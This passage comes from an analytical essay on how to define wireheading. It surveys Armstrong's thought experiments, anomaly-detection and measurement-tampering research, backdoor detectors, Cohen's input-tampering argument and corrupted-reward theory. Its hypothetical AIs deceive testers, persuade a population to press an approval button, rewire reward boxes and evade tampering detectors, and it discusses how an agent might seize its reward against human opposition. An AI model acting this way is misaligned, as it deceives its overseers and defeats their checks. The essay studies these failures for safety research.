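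In the other, an AI has to keep a reservoir of 100,000 cubic metres clean. Its reward is the share of a country's 50 million people who press a button marked "approve". It leaves the water dirty and persuades everyone to press the button. This is a larger version of Armstrong's case, in which an AI tricks one tester into pressing such a button. The people's bodies take up about 3.5 million cubic metres in total. Suppose the AI can affect only these people and the reservoir, and that nothing else varied with its reward.

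| Action | Wireheading? | *N*, using the goal | *N*, using what the agent can affect | *N*, using what varied with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump air into the domes | Yes | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge the battery | No | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 |
| Reset the voltmeter | Yes | 50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.98 |
| Persuade the population | Yes | 35 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

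No threshold works for either substitute. A threshold high enough to count the persuasion campaign as wireheading also counts the AI that charges its battery, even though that AI is only doing its job. Armstrong's definition excludes the battery case because an agent that charges its battery is moving towards *G*, but this condition also uses the goal.

The table also raises a doubt about narrowness itself. Even with the goal in the denominator, *N* is 50 for the voltmeter and 35 for the population, because both are much larger than the things they measure. Under a literal reading of Armstrong's definition, the AI could tamper with either. The cases in that column can instead be sorted by whether *N* is close to 1. It is close to 1 for the battery and the carbon dioxide because the AI changes the thing the goal is about, which we could check without measuring any sizes.

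A defender might reply that we should count information instead of volume. A measurement condenses a complicated situation into a few numbers, as the vote condenses 50 million opinions into one percentage. The vote then counts as narrow, which is the correct result. But the battery's voltage is also a single number, so it counts as narrow too, even though the voltage is the actual goal.

### The growing domes

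The affected part of the world can also grow gradually, so any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the 10,000 barometers are evenly spaced over the Earth and the AI keeps enlarging the domes. When each dome is a hemisphere with a radius of one kilometre, *N* is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. At ten kilometres, a dome could cover a town, and *N* is about 0.004. If the domes then grow outwards but no higher, they start to touch at a radius of about 120 kilometres and cover nine tenths of the planet. Finally, they merge into one dome round the whole Earth, and *N* is 1.

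Armstrong considers the small domes clearly wireheading and the single large one clearly not. Since the first case can change gradually into the second, he concludes that ambiguous cases must exist and that no definition can be perfectly sharp. A formal rule could still treat *N* as a matter of degree and leave the middle cases undecided.

A commenter on his post objected that an agent would have no reason to build the medium-sized domes. A small change in a goal can abruptly change the best way to pursue it. An AI whose goal is high barometer readings builds the smallest domes that will do, while one whose goal is high pressure everywhere encloses the planet. The commenter argued that no reasonably simple goal would lead to something in between.

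If this is right about which cases are likely to come up, the vagueness matters less in practice, but borderline cases are still possible. The size of the domes depends on circumstances as well as on the goal. If inspectors regularly cleared away anything built within five kilometres of a barometer, an AI that cared only about the readings would have a reason to build domes more than five kilometres in radius. A definition would still have to deal with such cases.

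### The same loop in two games

Armstrong's other borderline example comes from a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. Most people take its aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

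DeepMind (2020) attributes this to a shaping reward (a reward for steps towards a goal), which made going in circles the best policy. Armstrong agrees that the score did not match the goal but thinks the agent was probably not wireheading. The world of CoastRunners is not very rich, and the agent is supposed to drive round and hit targets there, which it did in an unusual way.

Armstrong then imagines the same behaviour in some corner of SimCity, a game in which the player builds a city and has to balance tax revenue, population, amenities and much else. The score is supposed to reflect all of these, so an agent that earned a high score by going round in circles would be much closer to controlling a narrow measurement channel. He admits that such verdicts involve some judgement.

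"Narrow" here seems to mean that the behaviour involves few of the many things the score is meant to cover. Physical size can't explain the difference, since the lagoon is also a small part of the racecourse. Nor can we avoid mentioning a goal by counting the variables in the game instead. Suppose the designer of the SimCity agent only wanted a boat that could hit targets on the city's river, and used the score for that. The game would have just as many variables, but the circling boat would be no more a case of wireheading than it was in CoastRunners.

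## Defining wireheading by a change in how the measurement comes about

Defining wireheading by place requires deciding where the measurement channel begins, and defining it by size requires knowing what the goal concerns. Another definition, which requires neither, is that wireheading occurs when the readings no longer arise in the way they normally do. When the weather AI builds its domes, pumps raise the barometer readings, which in earlier years rose because of the weather. Someone could notice this change without knowing why anybody wanted the readings.

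### Jumps in the sensor data

The simplest test of this kind is to check for discontinuities. Many physical quantities, such as the position of a car, can't go from one value to another without passing through the values in between. A sensor that reports such a quantity should produce a continuous record, so a jump suggests that something has interfered with the sensor. For example, a cleaning robot that splashes water on its camera would cause an abrupt change in the picture.

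Let *s*(*t*) be the sensor's output at time *t*, and *a*(*t*) the agent's action. The output changes according to

d*s*/d*t* = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*)),

which does for continuous time what the transition probabilities do for a world that moves in steps. As long as *f* stays finite, *s* cannot jump. Neither the agent nor the person running the test needs to know *f*.

Suppose an agent moves along a line from 0 to 1 at up to 0.1 per second, with a sensor at 1. Its reward is −*s*, where *s* is the sensor's reading, so the designer wants it to go to 0. The reading equals the agent's position until the agent touches the sensor, which then malfunctions and gives unpredictable values. If one of these is 0, the agent could learn to go to 1 instead. The record would show this, because *s* would fall from nearly 1 to 0 in an instant, whereas moving from 1 to 0 takes at least ten seconds.

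The result of this test doesn't depend on what the designer wanted, but many systems that aren't wireheading also produce jumps. For example, contact forces begin suddenly when a robot arm picks something up. A defender of the test could check the arm's position instead, since that still changes continuously. But this doesn't help with a camera facing a television, because the whole picture changes at every cut even though no one has touched the camera.

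A capable agent could also learn about the test and evade it. The weather AI could reset its barometers by a hundredth of a hectopascal at a time. The domes would pass without any such trick, because pumps raise the pressure smoothly. But repairing a stuck barometer would fail the test, because the reading would jump. The test is probably better at detecting damaged sensors than at detecting wireheading.

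### The normal reason for a reading

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a more general idea. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting information a model has learned. In its example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. We want to distinguish cases where the model's prediction is based on the diamond staying in the vault from those where it is based on someone tampering with the cameras.

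ARC assumes that we have a set of *trusted cases*, in which the diamond appeared to stay in the vault and really did. We look for an explanation, *π*, of how the model's internal computation leads it to predict an undisturbed diamond in these cases. When the model makes the same prediction about a new case, we check whether *π* still explains the prediction.

More abstractly, let *f*(*x*) be a number that the model computes from an input *x*, with average E[*f*] over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, we ask how much of the difference

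*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation among the trusted cases. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. *Mechanistic* anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look ordinary.

ARC tests the idea on a case in which a robber, between two frames of video, replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica, so the picture doesn't change. A diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms form a stable arrangement that survives small disturbances, but here the robber has replaced the whole arrangement. ARC suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and have a diamond still appear on camera for the normal reason. It suggests that we could *define* "not stealing the diamond" as acting so that the diamond appears on camera for that reason.

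By the same approach, an agent wireheads when it gets high readings for a different reason from the one that produced them in the trusted cases. This definition doesn't mention a goal, and it doesn't need to specify where the channel begins, because a break at any link counts. It also correctly excludes repairing the barometer, since the repaired barometer responds to the atmosphere in the usual way.

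However, the definition needs an exact meaning for "reason". ARC said in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation, and that even if it had one, finding the explanations inside a real model might be impossible. Experimenters have therefore used substitutes, mostly statistical signs that a model is processing an input differently.

### Several measurements of one event

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments based on this idea. In measurement tampering, an AI manipulates several measurements of an outcome so that it seems to have succeeded when it hasn't. Each example in the paper has a text input, several yes-or-no measurements *m*₁, *m*₂, … and a true outcome *y*. In the trusted cases, every measurement equals *y*. The untrusted cases include *real positives* and *fake positives*. All the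 measurements are positive in both, but *y* is positive only in the real positives. The detector is never given *y* for the untrusted cases.

Roger and colleagues built four datasets:

| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault (short computer programs) | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | A robber leaves a rock as hard as the diamond, and other code fakes the remaining two checks | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
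| Generated stories | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | An AI forges the evidence instead of making a profit | The best method beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether an edited text has three features | Unrelated edits add the same features | The best method beats the baselines but falls well short of the ceiling |
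| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A function for adding two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No method beats the simplest baselines |

A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. This is a version of a standard measure called AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true outcomes.

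Most of their methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, then add a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. One probe learns from cases where the measurements disagree, such as when an AI hacks one of two cameras and the footage conflicts. It then checks for similar internal states in cases where all the measurements agree. Another probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives will differ more from the trusted positives than other real positives do.

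The results are encouraging mainly for the vault, which Roger and colleagues consider their least realistic dataset. Even there, they describe the best methods as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another. On the stories, some detectors that relied on the trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real cases. The trusted stories were deliberately simple, and the patterns these detectors learned from them tended to produce the wrong ranking on harder stories.

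The language model had difficulty predicting the test results at all, which may be a more basic cause of the failure on function correctness. But a function that doubles its first input also passes its tests in the normal way: the computer runs the function, compares the answers and records a pass. In the terms used so far, this is specification gaming, so a test for a break in the measurement process would not detect it.

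Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so no agent was trying to evade the detectors. (Training an agent against a detector raises further problems.)

### Better detectors since 2025

Later experiments tested how far detectors generalize from trusted cases. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The trusted cases were easy questions with names from the first list. The detectors then had to detect the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

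For Llama 3.1 8B, average scores were between 0.89 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic. The average was only 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, even though the model had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. For Mistral 7B, the sentiment score was 0.49. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on almost every dataset, which suggests that detectors had partly been flagging unfamiliar names instead of unfamiliar ways of answering. When a reading occurs for an unusual reason, many other things about the case may also be unusual, and a detector can score well by responding to any of them.

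Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure more directly whether two inputs rely on the same mechanism. They make many small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For each set of weights *w*, they record the model's loss (a measure of error) *ℓ*(*zᵢ*; *w*) on every trusted example *zᵢ*. They also record its loss on the new input *x*, treating the model's original answer *ŷ* as correct. In its basic form, the score is the average correlation

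mean over *i* of Corr( *ℓ*(*zᵢ*; *w*), *ℓ*(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*) ).

If the model recognizes aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. But if it called a picture an aeroplane because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker had taught it to respond to, the loss on that picture will correlate only weakly with the loss on the ordinary ones.

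Hidden triggers like the checkerboard are called *backdoors*, and Keenan and colleagues have a method that detects them well. One of their language models gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 on this backdoor, while the best of four rival methods that read the model's internal state scored 0.76. On a model that had learned to hide its backdoor from such rivals, the method scored 1.00 and the rivals scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

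This is progress on detecting a different mechanism, but a backdoor is easier to define than tampering because an attacker has deliberately added a second mechanism to the model. Roger and colleagues had already pointed out that the trusted examples in backdoor research also usually resemble the clean examples the detector is later run on, whereas with tampering they cover only the easy situations that people understand.

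### False readings and real changes

The detectors described so far look inside a model. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, instead look for a break in the causal relations between measured quantities, and they don't need trusted cases. They distinguish the true value *Xⱼ*\* of each variable from its recorded value *Xⱼ*. Normally,

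*Xⱼ*\* = *fⱼ*(true values of its causes, *Uⱼ*) and *Xⱼ* = *Xⱼ*\*,

where *Uⱼ* is random variation. In a *mechanistic anomaly*, some outside value replaces *Xⱼ*\* itself. In a *measurement anomaly*, an outside value replaces only the record *Xⱼ*. The record has no effects in the model, so a false reading leaves everything else alone, whereas a real change can spread to whatever the variable influences.

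Wind gives a simple example, because air flows from high pressure to low. Let *P*\* be the true pressure at a weather station, in hectopascals above its surroundings, and suppose it is usually within 2 of zero. Let *V*\* be the speed of the wind blowing outwards, in metres per second, with

*V*\* = 0.5 *P*\* + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. One day the barometer shows 10 and the wind gauge shows 0.2. If the pressure had really risen by 10, the wind should be about 5, and 0.2 is more than nine standard deviations below that. If the barometer is wrong and the true pressure is near zero, a wind of 0.2 is quite ordinary. So the reading is probably false.

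The pressure could still have really risen at the same time as the wind gauge failed. Suhr and colleagues treat anomalies as rare and independent, so an explanation that needs two of them has a low prior probability. If each anomaly happens on one day in a hundred, both happen on the same day only once in ten thousand days.

They applied the method to 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record showed a journey of 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes, although the trip ended almost where it began and the fare was only $2.50. The method classified the distance as a false reading. Another trip of 1.8 miles cost $52. The method classified this as a real change in how the fare arose, and the metadata confirmed this by showing that the trip had the flat fare for Kennedy airport.

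Suhr and colleagues also prove when data can distinguish false readings from real anomalies. Suppose that we know the causal diagram and how the variables normally behave, that no hidden factor influences two of them, and that each variable is a polynomial function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. Suppose also that, for each variable, false readings and real anomalies follow the same Gaussian distribution. Then, except for a negligible set of models, the data determine how often each variable has each kind of anomaly, provided that it affects some other variable in the diagram. If it doesn't, even infinite data cannot separate the two kinds. For example, a weather station's data could not separate false pressure readings from real pressure anomalies if the station recorded neither wind nor anything else that depends on pressure. Even when the data determine the frequencies, the method can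 misclassify individual cases.

The method assumes that faults are independent, which is doubtful for an AI that wants a high reading. If the AI sets the barometer to 10 and the wind gauge to 5, the readings could be explained by two faults or by one real change, and the assumed rates favour the real change by about a hundred to one. The method also assumes that readings have no effects of their own, as Suhr and colleagues acknowledge. But a reward reading does have effects, because the AI learns from it and then acts on the world.

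The last doubtful assumption is that we know which quantity each reading measures. The model pairs every record with exactly one true quantity. If we pair the barometer with the atmosphere, the domes produce a false reading, since the wind doesn't change. If we pair it with the air around it, they produce a real change, which we could confirm by finding that water boils at a slightly higher temperature inside a dome. This is the earlier choice of where the world ends, and someone has to make it before the mathematics can be applied.

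The choice of cross-check matters too. Carbon dioxide spread evenly through the atmosphere would raise the pressure everywhere. Wind depends on differences in pressure, so it might hardly change, and using it as the check could lead us to classify a real rise as false. The boiling point of water outside the domes would be a better check.

### New ways to succeed

The carbon dioxide example is also a problem for a definition based on normal reasons. No trusted case includes an AI filling the atmosphere with gas, so the readings rise for a new reason and the definition counts this as wireheading. It would also count an AI as wireheading if it had always charged its battery from the mains and one day used a solar panel. Roger and colleagues say that a detector should not flag real successes just because they fall outside the trusted cases, but avoiding this requires a way to decide which new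 reasons are acceptable.

We could describe the normal reason more loosely. If it is "the barometers respond to the pressure of the atmosphere", the carbon dioxide passes and the domes fail. If it is "the barometers respond to the air around them", both pass. Both descriptions fit every trusted case, because the atmosphere and the air around the barometers always had the same pressure when nobody interfered.

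Roger and colleagues observe that a badly executed honest plan usually makes all the measurements negative, while a badly executed attempt at tampering may make them disagree. A more promising test is therefore to ask what the readings would have been if the AI had done only half of what it did. With half the carbon dioxide, every barometer would show a smaller rise, but with half the domes, some would read high and others normal. This separates the two cases without mentioning the goal or measuring any volumes.

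However, the test gives the wrong result in other cases. If the hospital's AI pumped air into only half of its treatment chambers, the barometers would disagree, so the test flags the pumping even though it is the AI's job. The test assumes that all the barometers measure the same thing, which is true for the weather AI but not for the hospital's. It also flags an AI that protects the barometers from tampering. Suppose that vandals try to reset the barometers and the AI stops them. If it had stopped only half of the vandals, the readings would conflict. Roger and colleagues know of no way to distinguish such cases from tampering by the AI itself.

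| Action | Wireheading? | Do readings jump? | New reason for the readings? | Do readings disagree if half done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump air slowly into domes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fill the atmosphere slowly with carbon dioxide | No | No | Yes | No |
| Repair several stuck barometers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pump air slowly into hospital chambers, as in the trusted cases | No | No | No | Yes |

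None of the three tests alone matches the second column. Only the action in the first row fails both of the last two tests, so counting an action as wireheading when it fails both sorts these four cases correctly. But this combined test would still misclassify a hospital AI that found a new way of filling its chambers.

### Certifying the trusted cases

A definition based on trusted cases needs someone to certify them, and it isn't obvious whether this brings values back in. An inspector can check that the barometers agree with the atmosphere on a particular day without knowing whether anyone wants the pressure to be high. A designer who wanted high pressure and one who wanted low pressure could use her certificates equally well, and a definition that relied on them would treat both designers' AIs alike. So certification requires less than a full account of what anyone values.

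But she does need to know what the barometers are supposed to measure. An inspector at the hospital would certify a day when the barometers matched the pressure in the chambers, even if the pressure outside was different. For the weather AI, the same day would count as a failed measurement. As with the labels a designer might add to a model, a fixed set of trusted cases passes the same-verdict test, but designers whose goals concern different quantities would certify different sets.

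Certifying the trusted cases also takes more than checking that the readings were right, because, as Keenan and colleagues note of their own method, the mechanisms behind the examples must be trusted as well as the outputs. They found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted set contained the backdoor they were looking for. But if tampering were common in the trusted cases, it would become part of what counts as normal. Suppose a weather AI had built small domes from its first day, and its inspectors had checked the pressure only beside the barometers. Its high readings would then count as coming about in the usual way.

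## The case that wireheading exists only relative to a goal

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong argues that wireheading is not a natural category, and that an action can be wireheading only relative to some goal. Whoever certifies the trusted cases has to know what the barometers are for, and Armstrong thinks any definition of wireheading will depend on this kind of knowledge.

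### The tester and the inspector

In Armstrong's example, the builders of an AI invite someone to help test it. The tester presses a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on that button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. Armstrong considers this a clear case of wireheading.

Now suppose the visitor is a meddlesome government inspector, and the builders want him to press the button so that he will leave their research alone. The AI tricks him in the same way, and this time it has done what its builders wanted. The software and the behaviour are the same in both cases, but only the first is wireheading, because the tester's press was a stand-in for good behaviour, while the inspector's press was itself the goal.

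Some readers may hesitate to call the second case good service, because the AI deceived someone. But we can object to the deception without thinking that the AI wireheaded, and Armstrong has another example in which nobody is deceived. A box receives observations and outputs a reward as a voltage. The agent opens the box and rewires it so that the voltage is always high. This looks like the plainest kind of wireheading, much like the weather AI rewriting its counter, but if the designers need a high voltage to power a device, the agent has done its job. In that case, the box's original rule for turning observations into rewards was only a fact about how the box happened to work.

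The goal need not belong to a designer. Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on the post, compared wireheading to heroin addiction. He said that taking the drug can feel like getting what you want, and that it looks like wireheading only to someone who judges it by another goal, such as evolution's. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that addicts can at other times prefer not to have the drug. He said that with his own milder addictions, such as the news, he had done things he didn't want to do before, during or after doing them. So the same action can be wireheading relative to one of a person's goals but not another.

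### Checking the steps

We can state the argument using the same-verdict test. Let *W*(*M*, *a*, *G*) be the correct verdict on action *a* in model *M* when the goal is *G*. Let *G*₁ be the goal that the AI behaves well, and *G*₂ the goal that the visitor presses the button.

1. *W*(*M*, *a*, *G*₁) = yes.
2. *W*(*M*, *a*, *G*₂) = no.
3. If *D* is a syntactic definition, *D*(*M*, *a*, *G*₁) = *D*(*M*, *a*, *G*₂).
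4. A correct definition agrees with *W* in every clear case.

It follows that no syntactic definition is correct, since *D* would have to return both yes and no. Step 3 is true by the definition of "syntactic". Step 4 sets a high standard, though. A rule that went wrong only when designers wanted something odd could still be very useful, and the argument doesn't count against it.

Steps 1 and 2 assume that *M* is the same in both cases, which isn't quite true of the story as Armstrong tells it. A tester and an inspector have different jobs, and different things happen after each presses the button. If the model includes those details, a syntactic definition can give a different verdict in each case. The story can easily be repaired by using one official whose press both records that the AI has passed and ends his visit. One company wants an honest assessment from him and another wants him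 gone, so the two cases differ only in what the companies want. The same repair works for the box if the device is connected in both cases and only one designer cares whether it runs.

The repaired argument applies to any action that raises the reward. If the goal is a high reward, however it comes about, the action achieves that goal and so isn't wireheading relative to it. A syntactic definition could therefore avoid false positives only by never classifying any action as wireheading.

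An innocent action can also become wireheading if the goal is different. The AI that charged its battery was doing its job because the designer wanted a charged battery. If she had wanted the AI to keep a solar panel working, and had used the battery's voltage to measure whether it was, charging the battery from the mains would have been wireheading.

### Killing and murder

Someone could instead reject step 2. "Murder" means wrongful killing, but a doctor can establish that one person killed another without deciding whether it was wrong. "Wireheading" may combine a description and a judgement in the same way. In both of Armstrong's cases the AI took control of the button, and the goal determines only whether it did so *wrongly*. The inspector case would then count as wireheading, even though the builders welcomed it.

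A commenter called avturchin suggested a neutral definition, under which an agent wireheads when it modifies itself to gain direct access to its reward function and sets the function to its maximum, so that changes in the outside world no longer affect it. Armstrong replied that this definition still needs the assumption that maximum reward is not what we actually want, because the reward function is part of the world, just as the AI is. Another commenter, Dagon, thought avturchin's proposal was a fine example of wireheading but not a definition, since many other behaviours also count.

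The reply is right that neutral descriptions exist. "The agent rewired the box" and "the official pressed the button because of a false belief" are true or false regardless of what anybody wants. But it is hard to find a neutral description that covers all the clear cases. Taken literally, avturchin's definition covers only self-modification, so it leaves out the domes and the tricked tester.

If we drop the self-modification and keep only the idea that the outside world stops affecting the reward, the definition covers too much. Suppose an AI is rewarded for keeping a greenhouse at 20 degrees, as measured by a thermometer inside. If it insulates and heats the greenhouse so well that the weather no longer affects its reward, it fits the definition even though it is doing its job perfectly. To exclude this case, we have to say what the thermometer is for, which is to make the reward depend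 on the temperature inside the greenhouse and not on the weather.

"Wireheading" is more like "misprint" than "killing". We can tell that someone has died without knowing their purpose. But whether a page contains a misprint depends on what the author meant to print, which nobody could learn from the ink alone. A critic who hates the book can still spot its misprints, and a misprint may even improve it.

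Wireheading works in much the same way, so the phrase "in the eye of the beholder" overstates the argument. A competitor who hopes the weather project will fail can still see that the AI with the domes has wireheaded relative to its designer's goal. When Tom Everitt asked whether the idea was analogous to the view that agency and intelligence depend on an observer's stance, Armstrong said it was, to some extent. But the stance here is a goal, and people can judge an action by a goal they don't share.

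The argument therefore rules out a goal-free definition that gets every clear case right, but it is compatible with neutral descriptions of particular acts, definitions that take a goal as input, and rules that work for the goals designers usually have.

### What the training data leave open

We might still be able to define wireheading without specifying the goal if we could infer the goal from the history of rewards. Armstrong's box also shows why this inference is difficult.

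Let *R* be the rule that the designers had in mind, and let *P*ₜ be the rule that the physical box actually follows at time *t*. The box receives an observation *o*ₜ. During training, before time 0, the agent has no way to alter the box, so *P*ₜ always equals *R*. The agent could learn to maximize either of two sums:

Σ *R*(*o*ₜ) or Σ *P*ₜ(*o*ₜ).

Suppose the box's reward is the barometer reading minus 1013, and that training included readings of 1008, 1013 and 1021, with rewards of −5, 0 and 8. The agent could be maximising either the sum of the readings minus 1013 or the sum of the numbers the box puts out. Later it finds that it can make the box put out 100 regardless of the reading. On a day when the reading is 1013, rewiring the box adds 0 to the first sum and 100 to the second. Nothing in training favours either answer, because both sums fit every reward the agent has received.

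Now suppose that the designers solve this problem, so that the agent pursues *R* whatever happens to the box. It no longer has a reason to rewire anything, but it can still raise *R*(*o*ₜ) by controlling *o*ₜ, for example by resetting the barometers. Let *w*ₜ be the state of the whole world, and let *F* be the set of functions *f* for which

*f*(*w*ₜ) = *R*(*o*ₜ) at every time before 0.

The atmosphere, the air around the barometers and the readings always agreed when nobody interfered, so *F* contains a function for each. The same doubt therefore arises again about the box's inputs. Armstrong thinks the easiest function to learn is probably the one that gives the actual physical reward, which is also the one most likely to lead to wireheading.

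### The number on the box

Cohen and colleagues turned this doubt into a prediction about how advanced agents will behave. Michael Cohen explains it in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The box is always right, so the proxy itself has no fault.

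The agent has to work out whether its reward equals the number on the box (the *distal* model) or the number that the camera sees (the *proximal* model). Both models explain the past equally well, but the agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward will be 1, so the agent will discard the distal model and try to control what the camera sees.

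Tests like this favour models closer to the agent. Changing what the camera sees while leaving the box alone can refute the distal model, but changing the number on the box refutes neither model, because the camera sees the change too. Some models are even closer to the agent than the camera model, such as one in which the reward equals the number the reading program sends down the wire.

Whether the agent will bother with the test depends on what it expects to gain. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the proximal model, *g* the extra reward per step that it could get if that model were true, *T* the number of steps it cares about, and *c* the cost of the test. Roughly speaking, the test is worth running if

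*pgT* > *c*.

Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. Since *g* can't exceed 1, the agent would gain at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹ from the test. If *p* were one in a hundred and the agent cared about the next million steps, the gain could be as much as 10,000.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

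| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | Narrow tasks that need no ideas about where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | An agent deliberately built to be pessimistic about the unknown |
| It has no large bias against the proximal model | A program that has only ever seen chessboards |
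| Testing the two models is cheap | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
| With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably do anything that we can't rule out in theory | An agent sealed in a box together with its human operator |
| It can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | An agent that is not yet much more capable than people |

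The first four imply that the agent will run the test and act on the result. The last two are about whether the agent could permanently take control of its reward despite human opposition. That matters for Cohen's forecast of catastrophe but not for the definition of wireheading.

Cohen accepts that a chess program would probably never consider the proximal model. "I get reward for winning at chess" is much simpler than a model containing the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. He thinks the difference in complexity shrinks for an agent that does useful work in the real world, because it has to understand cameras and computers anyway.

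One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that telling the agent this also requires a signal, such as a button. The proximal model can then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data but is slightly more complicated than before, while the distal model hasn't changed. Cohen was interested in whether many such steps could create a large enough bias against the proximal model.

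Others object that reinforcement learning doesn't make an agent want reward. Training selects agents that behave in certain ways, just as a breeder might choose the best dog in a litter without any of the dogs learning that there was a competition. Cohen replies with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the score as evidence of what it should be trying to do, and it can interfere with that evidence. This is a good answer for agents that keep discovering their goals, but it is less convincing for an agent that has a single familiar task, or one that has stopped learning and so has no reason to experiment.

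The agent that switches to the proximal model has made no mistake about the physical world, because its reward does come from what the camera sees. We therefore can't define wireheading as a misunderstanding of how the measurement works.

### Reward as evidence

An agent could treat its reward as evidence about something else instead of as the thing to maximize. In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx (2026) proposes that minds in general treat reward this way. On this view, a reward signal gives a mind evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, much as an image on the retina gives it evidence about distance. A manufactured reward is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

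This attractive description of what is wrong with wireheading assumes that the hidden quantity is already fixed. We can also check an illusion by walking up to the object or touching it, but an agent that learns about value only through its reward has no comparable way to check that reward.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), worked out how serious this is. They extend a Markov decision process by giving each state *s* a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) and a corruption function *C*ₛ. The agent sees only the observed reward,

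*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)).

In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In that state, *C*ₛ turns every true reward into 1, while in states where the sensor works, it leaves the true reward unchanged.

Armstrong's two visitors fit this model. When the AI tricks the visitor, the observed reward is 1 in both cases. The true reward is 0 if the builders wanted good behaviour and 1 if they wanted the press, so only the first case involves corruption. Someone who could see only the states, actions and observed rewards couldn't tell the two cases apart.

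But the model doesn't distinguish wireheading from other failures. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) lists wireheading, side effects, avoiding supervision and faulty sensors as things it covers.

The 2017 paper measures an agent's performance by its *regret*, the amount of true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. Let 𝓜 be a class of possible worlds, and let Reg(𝓜, *π*) be the largest expected regret of policy *π* in any of them, for a given starting state and length of time. The *no-free-lunch theorem* says that if 𝓜 allows every true reward function and every corruption function, then for every policy *π*,

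Reg(𝓜, *π*) ≥ ½ max over *π′* of Reg(𝓜, *π′*).

In other words, no policy can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy there is.

A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for both. In one world the shower is truly worth 1 and the cakes 0, and in the other the values are reversed. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction *x* of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − *x* per step in the first world and *x* in the second. At least one of these losses must be ½ or more, which is at least half the loss of 1 per step under the worst possible policy.

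Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this result isn't surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. It is more useful for finding out which assumptions would help.

They first assume that some states are safe from corruption and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. To make the world easy, they also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Even so, in some worlds an ordinary reward maximizer does almost as badly as possible, and so does an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward. In both cases the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of states. This happens because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a corrupt state that appears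 excellent.

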